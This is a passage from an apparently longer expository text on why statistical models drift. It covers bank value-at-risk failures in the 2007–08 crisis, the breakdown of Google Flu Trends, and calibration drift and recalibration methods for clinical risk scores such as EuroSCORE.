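In *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, Tran and Tran examine the records of seven large international banks and judge the banks more harshly. They found that simple GARCH-type models easily beat the banks' own VaRs, and they blame the banks for choosing unsuitable models. In their data, some banks' VaRs were too high even during the crisis, so estimation windows that adapt slowly cannot fully explain the errors.

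### UBS and risks with no price history

A faster estimate of volatility would have helped UBS little, because its VaR barely included the positions that lost it the most money. The bank wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008. *Subprime Crisis* (2008), a report by the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, attributes about $21.7 billion of that to super senior CDOs.

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of debt securities whose income goes to investors in order of rank. Losses fall on the lowest rank first and the super senior rank last. UBS assembled CDOs largely from slices of subprime mortgage pools, sold the lower ranks, and kept the super senior part, which paid too little interest to attract buyers. By the start of the crisis, UBS held about $50 billion of these super senior securities. They had the top credit rating, AAA, and people at the bank considered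 them almost risk-free.

That was reasonable only if mortgage pools ran into trouble separately. Suppose a CDO contains slices of 100 pools, and each slice starts to lose money when its pool has lost 5% of its value and is worthless when the pool has lost 8%. If a local recession ruins five pools, the lowest-ranked investors in the CDO absorb the losses. If house prices fall across the country and every pool loses 8%, all 100 slices become worthless and even the super senior investors lose everything. The commission noted that the lower ranks could erode suddenly in a falling market, so a AAA rating on a super senior CDO did not mean the same as a AAA rating on a government bond. Neither UBS nor the rating agencies allowed for this before August 2007.

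UBS accepted the rating without question when it measured risk. Its staff regarded the positions as "VaR neutral", so key internal risk reports omitted them. The bank also reported its positions after subtracting hedges, even where the hedge covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. UBS eventually wrote down its super senior CDO holdings by about 43%. A backtest could not have revealed this risk in advance, because a position that adds nothing to the VaR and has not yet lost money produces no exceptions.

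UBS's senior management relied mainly on stress tests, which estimate what the bank would lose in a bad scenario. But UBS built its scenarios from historical statistics and discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic. It also assumed that it could sell another large portfolio of AAA-rated securities within a month at an acceptable price. Trading in those securities largely stopped, and UBS wrote down almost $2 billion on the portfolio, which it had considered its liquidity reserve.

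Some people at the bank knew that conditions were changing. From the beginning of 2007, analysts in its research group questioned whether models could value subprime securities adequately, but they did not expect AAA-rated securities to suffer and gave no warning about them. The commission also blamed ambitious growth targets, cheap internal funding and weak follow-up, and concluded that no single factor explained the losses. But the failure of UBS's VaR was the reason such a large position attracted so little attention and needed so little capital.

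### Default models and the lenders who supplied their data

The value of a mortgage security depends on how many borrowers will default, which investors and rating agencies estimated with statistical models. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied subprime loans that lenders issued and sold to investors between 1997 and 2006. When lenders began selling many more of their mortgages, a model fitted to loans from earlier years systematically predicted too few defaults, particularly among borrowers for whom facts outside the standard data mattered most.

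Their explanation is that lenders had changed how they chose borrowers. Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and the same deposit. A loan officer who talks to them learns that half have secure jobs and a 4% chance of default, while the other half have insecure jobs and a 20% chance. A lender that keeps its loans accepts only the first 50, so the data show a 4% default rate for that score and deposit. A lender that sells its loans to investors who see only the score and deposit has little reason to reject the other 50, so it accepts all 100, and 12% default. The model still predicts 4% because its inputs have not changed.

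This is concept shift, and it arose partly because investors priced loans on the variables in the model. Lucas had described the same problem in economic models. As further evidence, Rajan, Seru and Vig found that as loan sales to investors grew, lenders increasingly set interest rates using only the reported variables, and the rates became worse predictors of default.

Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2008) argue in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* that the fall in house prices contributed more to the wave of foreclosures than weaker lending standards, which were not enough to cause it alone. A borrower who loses a job while prices are rising can sell the house and repay the loan, so even weak borrowers rarely default in those years. They also conclude from analysts' reports of the time that many analysts understood how much damage a fall in prices would do but thought one unlikely.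 In the terms of the bound for a clean record, those analysts had a fair idea of f, the failure rate after a regime change, but badly underestimated q, the chance that one would come.

### The 25-standard-deviation remark

In August 2007 several funds that traded shares by computer, including some run by Goldman Sachs, lost large sums within days. The bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said it was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". *How Unlucky Is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculated how rare such losses would be if daily results followed a normal distribution. A loss of 5 standard deviations would occur about once in 14,000 years, and one of 25 standard deviations about once in 10¹³⁵ years. The universe is roughly 10¹⁰ years old. The paper concluded that the models were wrong and that the losses could not be blamed on bad luck.

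People in finance know that extreme days are more common than the normal distribution implies. Under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much fatter tails, a 25-standard-deviation loss would come about once in 300 years. A fund could conceivably be that unlucky once, but three such days in a row, if the days were independent, would still take more than a trillion years. So even with fat tails, bad luck alone doesn't explain the losses. Either the standard deviation was badly out of date, or the losses on successive days had a common cause, or both.

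*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) proposes that at least one large fund had to sell quickly, which moved prices against other funds with similar strategies and holdings, and that those funds then cut their positions too. Price data from before so many funds held the same shares would not have shown this effect.

### Do shared risk models help to cause crises?

Critics of VaR had been making a more general version of this argument for years. Danielsson and Shin (2003), in *Endogenous Risk*, compared markets to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed when it opened in 2000. People walking independently would almost never fall into step, but once the bridge moved slightly, they all adjusted their stride in the same way, which made it move more. Similarly, a risk model that assumes traders' actions don't affect prices misses what happens when traders all respond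 to the same signal.

VaR limits can cause many banks to sell at once. For example, a bank with $10 million of capital might be barred from letting its VaR exceed that amount. If its VaR is 2.5% of its holdings, it can hold $400 million of securities. If volatility doubles, the VaR rises to 5% and the bank can hold only $200 million, so it has to sell half. When many banks use similar data and limits, they sell together, prices fall, measured volatility rises, and the limits tighten again. *The Impact of Risk Regulation on Price Dynamics* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2004) modelled this loop. *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (Danielsson, 2002) had already concluded that "a risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes."

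O'Brien and Szerszen doubted that banks' VaRs moved quickly enough to drive this loop, which requires limits that tighten while the market is falling. The correlations between different banks' VaRs ranged from −0.11 to 0.71 before June 2007 and from 0.58 to 0.82 during the crisis, which seems to support the loop. But O'Brien and Szerszen argue that the VaRs moved together because they were all rising slowly over many months, not because they jumped together when markets did. Jorion had made a similar point about 1998.

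The objection is strong against a rapid spiral driven by bank VaRs but weaker against a slow one. O'Brien and Szerszen themselves cite Adrian and Shin, who found that the VaRs of large financial institutions follow market volatility with a delay and argue that this makes those institutions shrink in bad times. The VaRs of five banks also provide no evidence about hedge funds, or about lenders who demand more collateral when prices swing.

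If O'Brien and Szerszen are right, the banks' VaRs did less to destabilise markets because they were slow to adjust. A GARCH-type VaR would have measured the danger better, but using it as a limit would have forced more selling at the worst time. No choice of window removes this conflict between measuring risk accurately and avoiding forced selling, and the conflict influenced the reforms that followed.

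### Stressed VaR

In 2009 the Basel Committee added a requirement called stressed VaR. A bank calculates VaR for its current positions a second time, using market data from a year of severe losses. It picks that year from a period that must include 2007. The bank holds capital for both figures, so the capital requirement at least doubled, as Gross and colleagues point out.

Suppose a bank's ordinary one-day VaR is $10 million and its stressed one-day VaR is $25 million. At the minimum multiplier, the ordinary VaR alone requires about $95 million of capital, and the two together require about $332 million. If volatility doubles and the ordinary VaR rises to $20 million, the total rises to about $427 million, an increase of 29%, whereas a requirement based on ordinary VaR alone would double. The bank therefore enters a crisis with more capital, and the crisis raises its requirement by a smaller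 percentage.

Stressed VaR removes the worst effect of a calm window, but it still depends on past crises. It estimates losses on today's positions as if the worst year on record were to return. A security that did not exist in that year needs a stand-in, much as UBS's CDOs were judged by the reputation of other AAA debt. Choosing the year also involves judgement, because the year with the single worst day may be milder overall than another. Gross and colleagues took the strictest approach and built an artificial stress period from the worst days on record. In their tests on a US share index from 1991 to 2020, losses rarely exceeded the stressed VaR under any model. This is to be expected of a measure built from the worst days, and it is little evidence of how the measure would perform in a different kind of crisis.

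### Expected shortfall

A 99% VaR is the loss at which the worst 1% of days begins, but it does not measure how large the losses on those days are. Two banks can both have a VaR of $10 million, although on days when losses exceed it, one loses $12 million on average and the other $60 million. Expected shortfall is the average loss beyond a chosen point, which the Basel Committee's later rules set at the start of the worst 2.5% of days. For normally distributed results, this gives almost the same figure as a 99% VaR (2.34 standard deviations against 2.33), but the two differ more when extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution predicts.

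Expected shortfall measures something more useful than VaR, but it is least reliable in the conditions for which regulators want it, because it depends on the scarcest observations. The worst 2.5% of a 250-day window is about six days. O'Brien and Szerszen estimated expected shortfall in four ways, and the results agreed reasonably well before the crisis. During the crisis, the average estimates for Bank 2 ranged from 3.0 to 10.0 on their standardised scale, depending on the method. When they checked one method more closely, actual losses on exception days were larger than predicted at all five banks, by 20% to 83%.

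As of early December 2026, US capital rules for trading are still based on VaR and stressed VaR. In March, the Federal Reserve (2026) and two other agencies proposed replacing the VaR-based measure with one based on expected shortfall. The proposal assumes longer selling times for assets that are harder to sell, which addresses part of the UBS problem, and adds a standard formula as a fallback for banks' own models. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reports that the proposal gave banks no deadline to comply. The Federal Reserve Board is scheduled to vote on the final rules on 10 December, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026).

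### The model-risk guidance of 2011

New formulas could not stop a bank from trusting a model for securities it had never been fitted to. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, the harm that comes from acting on a wrong or misused model. They asked for "effective challenge" by people with the knowledge, independence and standing to get a model changed. According to the Swiss commission, nobody at UBS had challenged the stress scenarios enough.

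The guidance described validation as examining whether a model's theory and data suit its purpose, monitoring whether it still works as products and markets change, and comparing its forecasts with outcomes. Reviewers can question a model's theory before anything has gone wrong, but comparing forecasts with outcomes, like any backtest, tests the model only under conditions that have already occurred.

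On 17 April 2026 the agencies rescinded the 2011 guidance and replaced it with a narrower version (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). The FDIC expects the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets (*Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, according to *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*.

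The 2011 text called for a review of each model at least once a year, and more often if conditions warranted. A reviewer of the five US banks' models in May 2007 would have found years of data with almost no exceptions, but within weeks, long before the next annual review, that record was no longer a guide to the VaR's accuracy. Outcomes alone were slow to reveal the change. At the exception rates of the crisis, a bank would have needed on average between 50 trading days and 185 (almost nine months), depending on the bank, to collect the five exceptions at which supervisors begin to ask questions.

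## Google Flu Trends, 2008–2015

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects reports from clinics and publishes, one to two weeks later, the percentage of patient visits that are for influenza-like illness, a set of symptoms such as fever and cough. In November 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate the same percentage with a delay of about a day. This is known as nowcasting, because the system estimated figures the CDC had not yet published rather than forecasting future flu.

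### From searches to an estimate

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues explained the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). They began with 50 million of the most common search queries in the United States and calculated each query's weekly share of all searches in each of nine regions. They tested each query separately. For each region, they fitted a model to three quarters of the weeks and measured how closely its estimates followed the CDC's figures in the remaining quarter. They repeated this until each quarter had been held out once, which gave 36 correlations per query. They then ranked the queries by a form of average of these correlations, without considering what the words meant.

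Adding together the top 45 queries gave the best estimates. All 45 concerned flu, related illnesses or remedies, but 19 of the next 55 had nothing to do with flu. One of those was "high school basketball", which is popular at the same time of year. The final equation was

logit(I) = α × logit(Q) + ε,

where I is the share of visits for flu-like illness, Q is the combined share of the 45 queries, ε is the error, and logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). The only number to fit was α. For small shares, logit(p) is close to ln(p), so if α were 1, doubling the share of flu searches would double the estimate, whether the people searching were ill or only worried.

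The estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's figures over the 128 weeks used for fitting. The team had held out 42 later weeks, up to May 2008, and the average correlation over those was 0.97. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that panic among healthy people could inflate the estimates.

### Two failures in opposite directions

A new flu virus, H1N1 or swine flu, spread through the United States in April 2009, less than a year after the last held-out week. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found that the system missed this first wave almost completely. Nationally, flu-like illness peaked at 2.7% of visits, while the system estimated 1.5%. Over the whole wave, the system estimated 3% of the actual excess above the normal seasonal level. In New York City, the peak was 14.3% of emergency department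 visits, and the estimate was 1.4%.

Google replaced the model in September 2009. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) reports that the new version used about 160 queries instead of about 40 and that its fitting data included the first wave. The new version tracked the larger autumn wave well at national level, estimating a peak of 7.1% when the actual peak was 7.7%.

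Its later errors were mostly in the other direction. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) found that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011. The worst error was in the week starting 13 January 2013, when the estimate was 10.56% and the CDC's figure was 4.52%.

Google had relied on correlation, which largely hid both failures. If the official figures for four weeks are 1%, 2%, 4% and 2%, and the estimates are 2%, 4%, 8% and 4%, the correlation is 1 even though every estimate is double the official figure. Like the AUROC, correlation is unaffected by this kind of error. Olson and colleagues found a squared correlation of 0.91 during the missed wave of 2009 and 0.90 during the 2012–13 season, when the estimated excess was 2.7 times the actual one.

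The measured correlation can also depend on a few weeks of data. Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, left out two weeks of intense media attention and found a correlation of 0.29 for the first wave. They still concluded that the original model had performed well during the pandemic, because the correlation from March to December was 0.91. The model's typical error over those months was three times as large as before.

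### Winter, the news, or Google's own changes

Lazer's team attributed the 2009 failure to overfitting and called the first model "part flu detector, part winter detector". With 50 million candidate queries and only 1,152 data points, some queries were likely to match the CDC's figures by chance. The data points came from only four winters, and the held-out weeks added a fifth, so a query that followed winter rather than flu could have passed every test.

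Cook and colleagues' evidence partly supports this account. Nearly half of the search volume in the first model concerned complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia. During the pandemic, searches for "symptoms of flu" kept following the official figures, but searches for the symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia fell behind. Unlike basketball searches, these were related to flu, but the relationship depended on the season, the virus or both. Such unstable relationships seem to explain the model's error in 2009 better than pure coincidence does. They do not explain the overestimates after 2011, which came from a model also trained on data from a spring and summer outbreak.

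In Google's own 2013 account, *Google Disease Trends*, Copeland, Romano and colleagues suggested that those errors arose because heavy media coverage had led worried people to search more. In 2008, searches for one of the system's queries had risen immediately after a newspaper printed it. Google had filters to remove such spikes, which usually lasted three to seven days, but the surge of 2012–13 lasted all season.

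Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues objected in a follow-up paper, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014), that the overestimates had started a year earlier. In the first week of 2012 the estimate was already about 65% too high, well before the heavy news coverage. They also noted that the 2009 model had worked during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu scare of 2009. That is weaker evidence, because Google had fitted the model to data from both periods. The coverage may well have made the 2012–13 errors worse, but it can't explain those of the previous winter.

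Lazer's team thought changes to Google's search service were a more likely cause. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest related searches, which could lead people who had typed a general flu query to search for treatments. In February 2012 it reported that searches for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough" now returned possible diagnoses, which could prompt people to look up the difference between flu and a cold. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold correlated closely with the system's errors.

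If this is right, Google's engineers changed the flu model's input data while improving a different product. The same amount of illness then produced more flu searches, which is concept shift. The dates fit, since the long run of high estimates began two months after the first change, but the evidence is circumstantial. Google announced 86 changes to search in June and July 2012 alone, so almost any error would have followed some change. Google also never published the flu model's queries, so outsiders could not test the effect directly.

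Copeland and colleagues refitted the same model to data from 2003 to 2012. Its estimate for the worst week fell from 10.56% to 8.21%, which removed about two fifths of the error. A model that gave each query its own weight estimated 5.82%, but Google chose that model after seeing the failure. Lasting changes in how people searched could explain the part of the error that refitting removed. The rest could be due to news coverage, or to older changes in searching that refitting to nine years of data only partly corrected.

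### Why two-week-old figures did better

Flu levels usually change slowly from week to week, so the latest official figure is a good estimate of the current one. In March 2009, a month before the pandemic, *The Future is Yesterday* (Goel, 2009) showed that a model using only the CDC's two most recent weekly figures did slightly better than search queries. Such a baseline also recovers after unexpected changes. *Improving the Timeliness of Data on Influenza-like Illnesses using Google Search Data* (Doornik, 2010) describes one built from past official figures and calendar effects such as school holidays. It missed the jump of late April 2009, as every model did, but was accurate again within two weeks because its input now included the new figures. Google's original model never recovered, because it took no official figures after the initial fitting.

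Doornik also proposed a simple repair, which was to start from the official figure of two weeks ago and add the change in Google's estimate since then:

corrected estimate = official figure two weeks ago + (Google's estimate now − Google's estimate two weeks ago).

If Google's estimates are too high by the same amount in both weeks, the error cancels. The next table applies this formula to the figures that Copeland and colleagues published for January 2013.

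| Week starting | Official figure | Google's estimate | Official figure two weeks earlier | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January | 4.33% | 10.11% | 6.07% | 8.28% |
| 13 January | 4.52% | 10.56% | 4.65% | 6.59% |
| 20 January | 4.22% | 9.41% | 4.33% | 3.63% |

The correction works poorly in the first week, because Google's error is still growing, but much better by the third. In all three weeks, the old official figure alone is more accurate than either estimate.

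Over a longer period, combining Google Flu Trends with official figures gave the most accurate estimates. Lazer's team measured an average error of 0.486 percentage points for Google Flu Trends, 0.311 for a model based on the time of year and official figures at least two weeks old, and 0.232 for a model that used both sources and adjusted for Google's recent errors. Official figures establish the level of flu, and searches help to show whether it is rising or falling. Kandula and Shaman (*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, 2019) used only the official data available at the time and found that a similar correction reduced the mean squared error by 44% over five seasons and by 80% in 2012–13.

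### The last versions and the case for refitting

Google updated the model again in October 2013. Lazer and colleagues reported that its estimates for the following season were too high in 23 of 31 weeks and overstated the peak by about 30%. The average error was 0.211 points, compared with 0.233 for official figures with seasonal adjustment and 0.085 for a combination of the two. With only one season of data, these national differences were not statistically significant, but the combination was clearly better across ten regions. Google's 2014 post *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* announced a version for 2014–15 that would learn continuously from official data.

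That version lasted one season. In August 2015, Google's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* announced that the company would stop running the public website and give its data to research institutions. Google told MobiHealthNews (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*) that the decision did not reflect any loss of confidence in the data.

Some researchers argued that the idea was sound and that Google had failed to keep the model up to date. Santillana et al. (2014) chose the queries and refitted their weights automatically every week. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) extended this approach with ARGO, a model that also uses past official figures, including figures from the same time in earlier seasons, and is trained only on the previous two years of data. ARGO weights each query separately and sets most weights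 to zero, keeping an average of 14 out of 100 queries each week.

The table below shows Yang and colleagues' results, converted to percentage points. Each number is a root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses.

| Season | Last week's official figure | Google Flu Trends | Searches, refitted weekly | ARGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
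| 2011–12 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 2012–13 | 0.50 | 2.22 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 2013–14 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 2014–15 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

Weekly refitting would have prevented most of the 2012–13 error, so the defence is largely right. But in both of the two bad seasons, refitting alone was no more accurate than repeating last week's figure. ARGO, which also used the official figures, was more accurate than that baseline in all five seasons. These results are retrospective, and the people who produced them knew how Google's model had failed. Even so, ARGO mistimed the 2012–13 peak, though by one week rather than about four.

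ARGO also still depends on Google. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an abrupt change to the search engine would make ARGO less accurate until the model adjusted. They also downloaded historical search frequencies for the same queries on 25 days in April 2015, and the numbers differed from one day's download to the next.

### What a baseline would have shown, and when

Google could have run a baseline alongside its model from the start, since it already used the CDC's figures to fit the model. By the middle of May 2009, the baseline would have caught up with the jump in flu, while Google's estimates remained far too low. Doornik told Google about the failure that summer, and Google introduced the revised model in September.

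The first sign of trouble with the revised model would have come in spring 2011, at the end of a season in which its estimates were slightly less accurate than simply reusing the previous week's official figure. The problem would have been hard to miss by spring 2012, about eight months before the model's worst week, because its typical error in the 2011–12 season was three times that of this baseline. The problem became widely known only in February 2013, when *Nature* reported it. In late January, Winstein (2013) had used public data to chart the gap between the model's estimates and the official figures in *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity*.

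Google checked the model after every season. In 2011, Cook and colleagues had promised annual updates, but Copeland and colleagues explain that Google left the 2009 model in place because it had performed well. It had done so when measured in percentage points, with an error of 0.49 points in 2011–12, only slightly larger than the 0.38 of the year before. But the error looked small because there was little flu that winter. The baseline's error fell from 0.34 to 0.16 points over the same period, which shows that 2011–12 was an easy season to estimate and that Google's model did badly in it.

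## Slow drift in clinical risk scores, 1999–2019

Clinical risk scores usually go wrong over many years, unlike Google's flu model, which failed within a year of its launch. The scores often keep ranking patients well even as their predicted probabilities become less accurate.

A clinical risk score estimates the probability of an outcome such as death from facts about the patient, including age, kidney function and the planned operation. Doctors often compare that probability with a threshold, so a score that overestimates risk leads to unnecessary treatment even if it ranks patients well, as the comparison of QRISK2 and NICE Framingham showed. Underestimates can be worse. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical heart attack score whose probabilities are 20 times too low. A patient with a 40% risk would be told it was 2% and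 go without preventive treatment.

Regulators also use risk scores to compare hospitals and surgeons. They add up the predicted risks of a hospital's patients to get an expected number of deaths, then divide the observed number by it. A hospital with sicker patients has more expected deaths, so the comparison doesn't penalise it for accepting them. But if the predicted risks are too high, the expected number of deaths will be too high as well, even if the score ranks patients well.

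### EuroSCORE and a decade of better surgery

EuroSCORE (the European System for Cardiac Operative Risk Evaluation), introduced in 1999, predicts whether a patient will die soon after heart surgery. According to *Cardiac surgery risk-stratification models*, its developers fitted it to about 13,300 patients who had surgery in eight European countries between September and December 1995.

Van Calster and colleagues summarise a test of the score on 317,292 operations performed in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths was already well below 1 at the start, at 0.73, and fell to 0.37. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

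Fewer patients died because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved. Those improvements may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on older and sicker patients, for whom the score predicts a higher risk. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers 15 years of national data, reports that mortality among patients in their eighties halved, to 4.4%, although their average EuroSCORE stayed high. Patients may also have become fitter for their age, in which case being 80 carried less risk than it had in 1995. The inputs and their relation to the outcome changed together, a combination that Moreno-Torres and colleagues had thought uncommon. Raw mortality fell by about a third, but the ratio of actual to predicted deaths fell by half, or roughly 7% a year.

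An outdated score of this kind makes almost every hospital look good. For a hospital that performed 1,000 operations on a typical mix of patients at the end of the period, the score predicts 76 deaths, but the national average is 28. If 56 patients die, twice the national average, the hospital's ratio of actual to predicted deaths is 0.74, and it seems to be doing better than expected. A reviewer who allows for chance would become suspicious only at about 93 deaths, more than three times the national average.

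In April 2006, Britain's society of heart surgeons and the Healthcare Commission published results for all heart units and some individual surgeons, using EuroSCORE as the standard. Every unit and surgeon was within the acceptable limits, and the press and public welcomed the news. Later that year, researchers reported that EuroSCORE predicted about twice as many deaths in north-west England as occurred. Keogh, who was president of the surgeons' society and a member of the commission, wrote in *Logistic, additive or historical* (2006) that the national data behind the published results supported this finding. The published results reflected a real improvement in British surgery, but they could not show whether any unit had fallen behind the others.

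Keogh also explained why halving every prediction would not be enough. In 2003, 1.3% of British patients died after a mitral valve repair, but 6.2% died when surgeons combined it with coronary surgery. EuroSCORE gave both operations the same weight. This matters less when comparing hospitals, because most perform a similar mix of operations, but a surgeon who specialises in the harder ones would look worse than an equally skilled colleague who does the easier ones.

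### Kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals

EuroSCORE is a single regression model, so other methods might not drift as it did. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) trained seven models on the same data, from patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003. The models predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, during the hospital stay. The researchers then tested each model, unchanged, on patients from the next nine years.

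Discrimination remained stable in all seven models, with an AUROC of roughly 0.75. Over the same years, the share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and every model overestimated the risk. A model that still predicted an average risk of 7.7% in 2012 would have overestimated it by about a quarter. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of clinical AI systems in use, also found that calibration deteriorated before discrimination did.

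The overestimation kept growing in the regression models but stayed small and stable in a neural network and in a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. In her thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), Davis repeated the comparison for deaths within 30 days of admission. There, logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, drifted about as little as the random forest, so a model does not have to be complex to drift slowly.

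The growing overestimation of risk was closely linked to the falling rate of kidney injury. The methods differed partly because some were less affected by changes in the mix of patients. This is plausibly because a simple regression can be right on average for the patients of 2003 but too high for some groups and too low for others. When the sizes of those groups change, the errors no longer cancel out. Davis concluded that regression models need more frequent checks, but that developers should routinely reassess every model. The data for both outcomes came from one health system, so the methods could rank differently elsewhere.

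### When a useful score spoils its own accuracy

Some scores lose accuracy because doctors act on them. Patients with a high predicted risk get treatment and avoid the outcome, so the predictions look wrong. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless*, argue that the better a score and its treatments work, the faster the score will seem to deteriorate. They also warn that refitting the score may not be the best response.

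Suppose 100 patients have the same facts on record and so the same predicted risk of kidney injury. Doctors treat the 80 who look sickest. Without treatment, 28 of those 80 would suffer an injury, but with it only 8 do. Of the 20 untreated patients, 2 suffer one. The risk without treatment was therefore 30%, but the hospital records only 10 injuries among the 100 patients, so a score refitted to its new data gives such patients a 10% risk. Refitting on the untreated patients alone also gives 10%, because they were the ones who looked healthiest. If the hospital then treats only patients with a predicted risk above 20%, the next 100 patients with the same facts on record get no treatment, and 30 of them suffer an injury.

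In *Explicit causal reasoning is needed...*, Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) warn of this error, in which a refitted score rates high-risk patients as low-risk because doctors successfully treated similar patients in the past. They argue that a score used to decide on treatment should estimate the "treatment-naïve" risk, the risk if nobody intervenes. Lenert and his co-authors had proposed including treatments in the model, but Sperrin and colleagues reply that this is not enough without an explicit causal method. In the example, such a method would need data on what made some patients look sicker to their doctors. If the records don't contain that information, adding more records of the same kind will not recover the 30%.

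Refitting can also make a score too pessimistic. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with a predicted chance of at least 10%. The patient does not get ECMO and dies. When developers retrain the model on such deaths, it predicts even lower chances of survival for similar patients.

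The damage may spread from one score to another if both use the same hospital's data. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting* summarises a study that examined this problem and concluded that hospitals need to track which patients' care a model has influenced.

### Adjusting the intercept, the slope or every weight

Most traditional risk scores are logistic regressions of the form

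logit(p) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …,

where p is the patient's risk, each x is a risk factor, each b is the weight of that factor, and a is the intercept, which sets the general level of risk. The simplest repair changes only the intercept until the expected number of deaths equals the observed number. This multiplies every patient's odds of dying by the same amount.

A second repair also adjusts the slope:

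new logit = c + d × old logit.

If d is below 1, the predictions move closer together. That helps when they are too extreme, as in an example from *Perioperative risk scores* where patients with a predicted risk of nearly 100% have the outcome 75% of the time. The most thorough repair is a full refit, which re-estimates every weight.

The table below compares the three ways of repairing the old score, using 10,000 invented heart operations. The old score treats being over 75 and having a weak heart as equally dangerous, but care for weak hearts has since improved more than care for patients over 75.

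| Patients | Number | Old score | Actual mortality | Intercept adjusted | Intercept and slope adjusted | Full refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither risk factor | 5,000 | 2% | 1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Over 75 only | 2,000 | 8% | 4% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Weak heart only | 2,000 | 8% | 2% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Both | 1,000 | 27% | 8% | 10.7% | 8.1% | 8.0% |
| All patients | 10,000 | 6.9% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

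All three repairs make the predicted total match the observed total. Adjusting only the intercept leaves the predictions too extreme, and applying a slope of about 0.74 largely corrects this. Only the full refit shows that age has become a greater risk than a weak heart.

EuroSCORE's weights changed in a similar way. Hickey, Kendall and colleagues compared methods of updating the score, using more than 300,000 operations in England and Wales from 2001 to 2011. The intercept fell steadily as mortality declined. The weight for urgent surgery stayed about the same, but poor function of the left ventricle and surgery on the aorta in the chest came to add less risk than in the original score. Hickey's team concluded that EuroSCORE needed either periodic refitting or a dynamic model, whose weights change continuously as new data arrive. *Improved Prediction by Dynamic Modeling* (2016) tried six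 methods on Dutch operations from 2007 to 2012, and several brought similar improvements, according to *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*.

Refitting a whole model takes more data than adjusting its intercept. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* notes that a full refit is usually not the first choice in clinical use, because the new sample is often small and the model may overfit. Using a longer period provides more patients but includes older data. If mortality changes steadily over five years, a model fitted to all five will be right for the middle of that period, as Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*. At EuroSCORE's rate of drift, such a model's predictions would be about a fifth too high when the refit was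 finished. Dynamic models can reduce this lag by giving older data less weight.

Jenkins and colleagues favour continual updating but acknowledge that a patient whose health has not changed may get a different risk next month, and that each new version of the model can be tested only on the next few patients. They also note that comparing hospitals requires a common standard, which may be a reason not to use a dynamic model. If the standard is always up to date, the average hospital always has a ratio of observed to expected deaths of 1, however much surgery improves. A fixed standard makes progress visible, but by 2011 a hospital with twice the average mortality would have looked good against EuroSCORE.

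### Should developers find the cause first?

Jenkins and colleagues want models to be repaired sooner after the data change, because doctors may make wrong decisions in the meantime. EuroSCORE's successor appeared about 13 years after the original, whereas the developers of QRISK, the British cardiovascular score, now update it every year.

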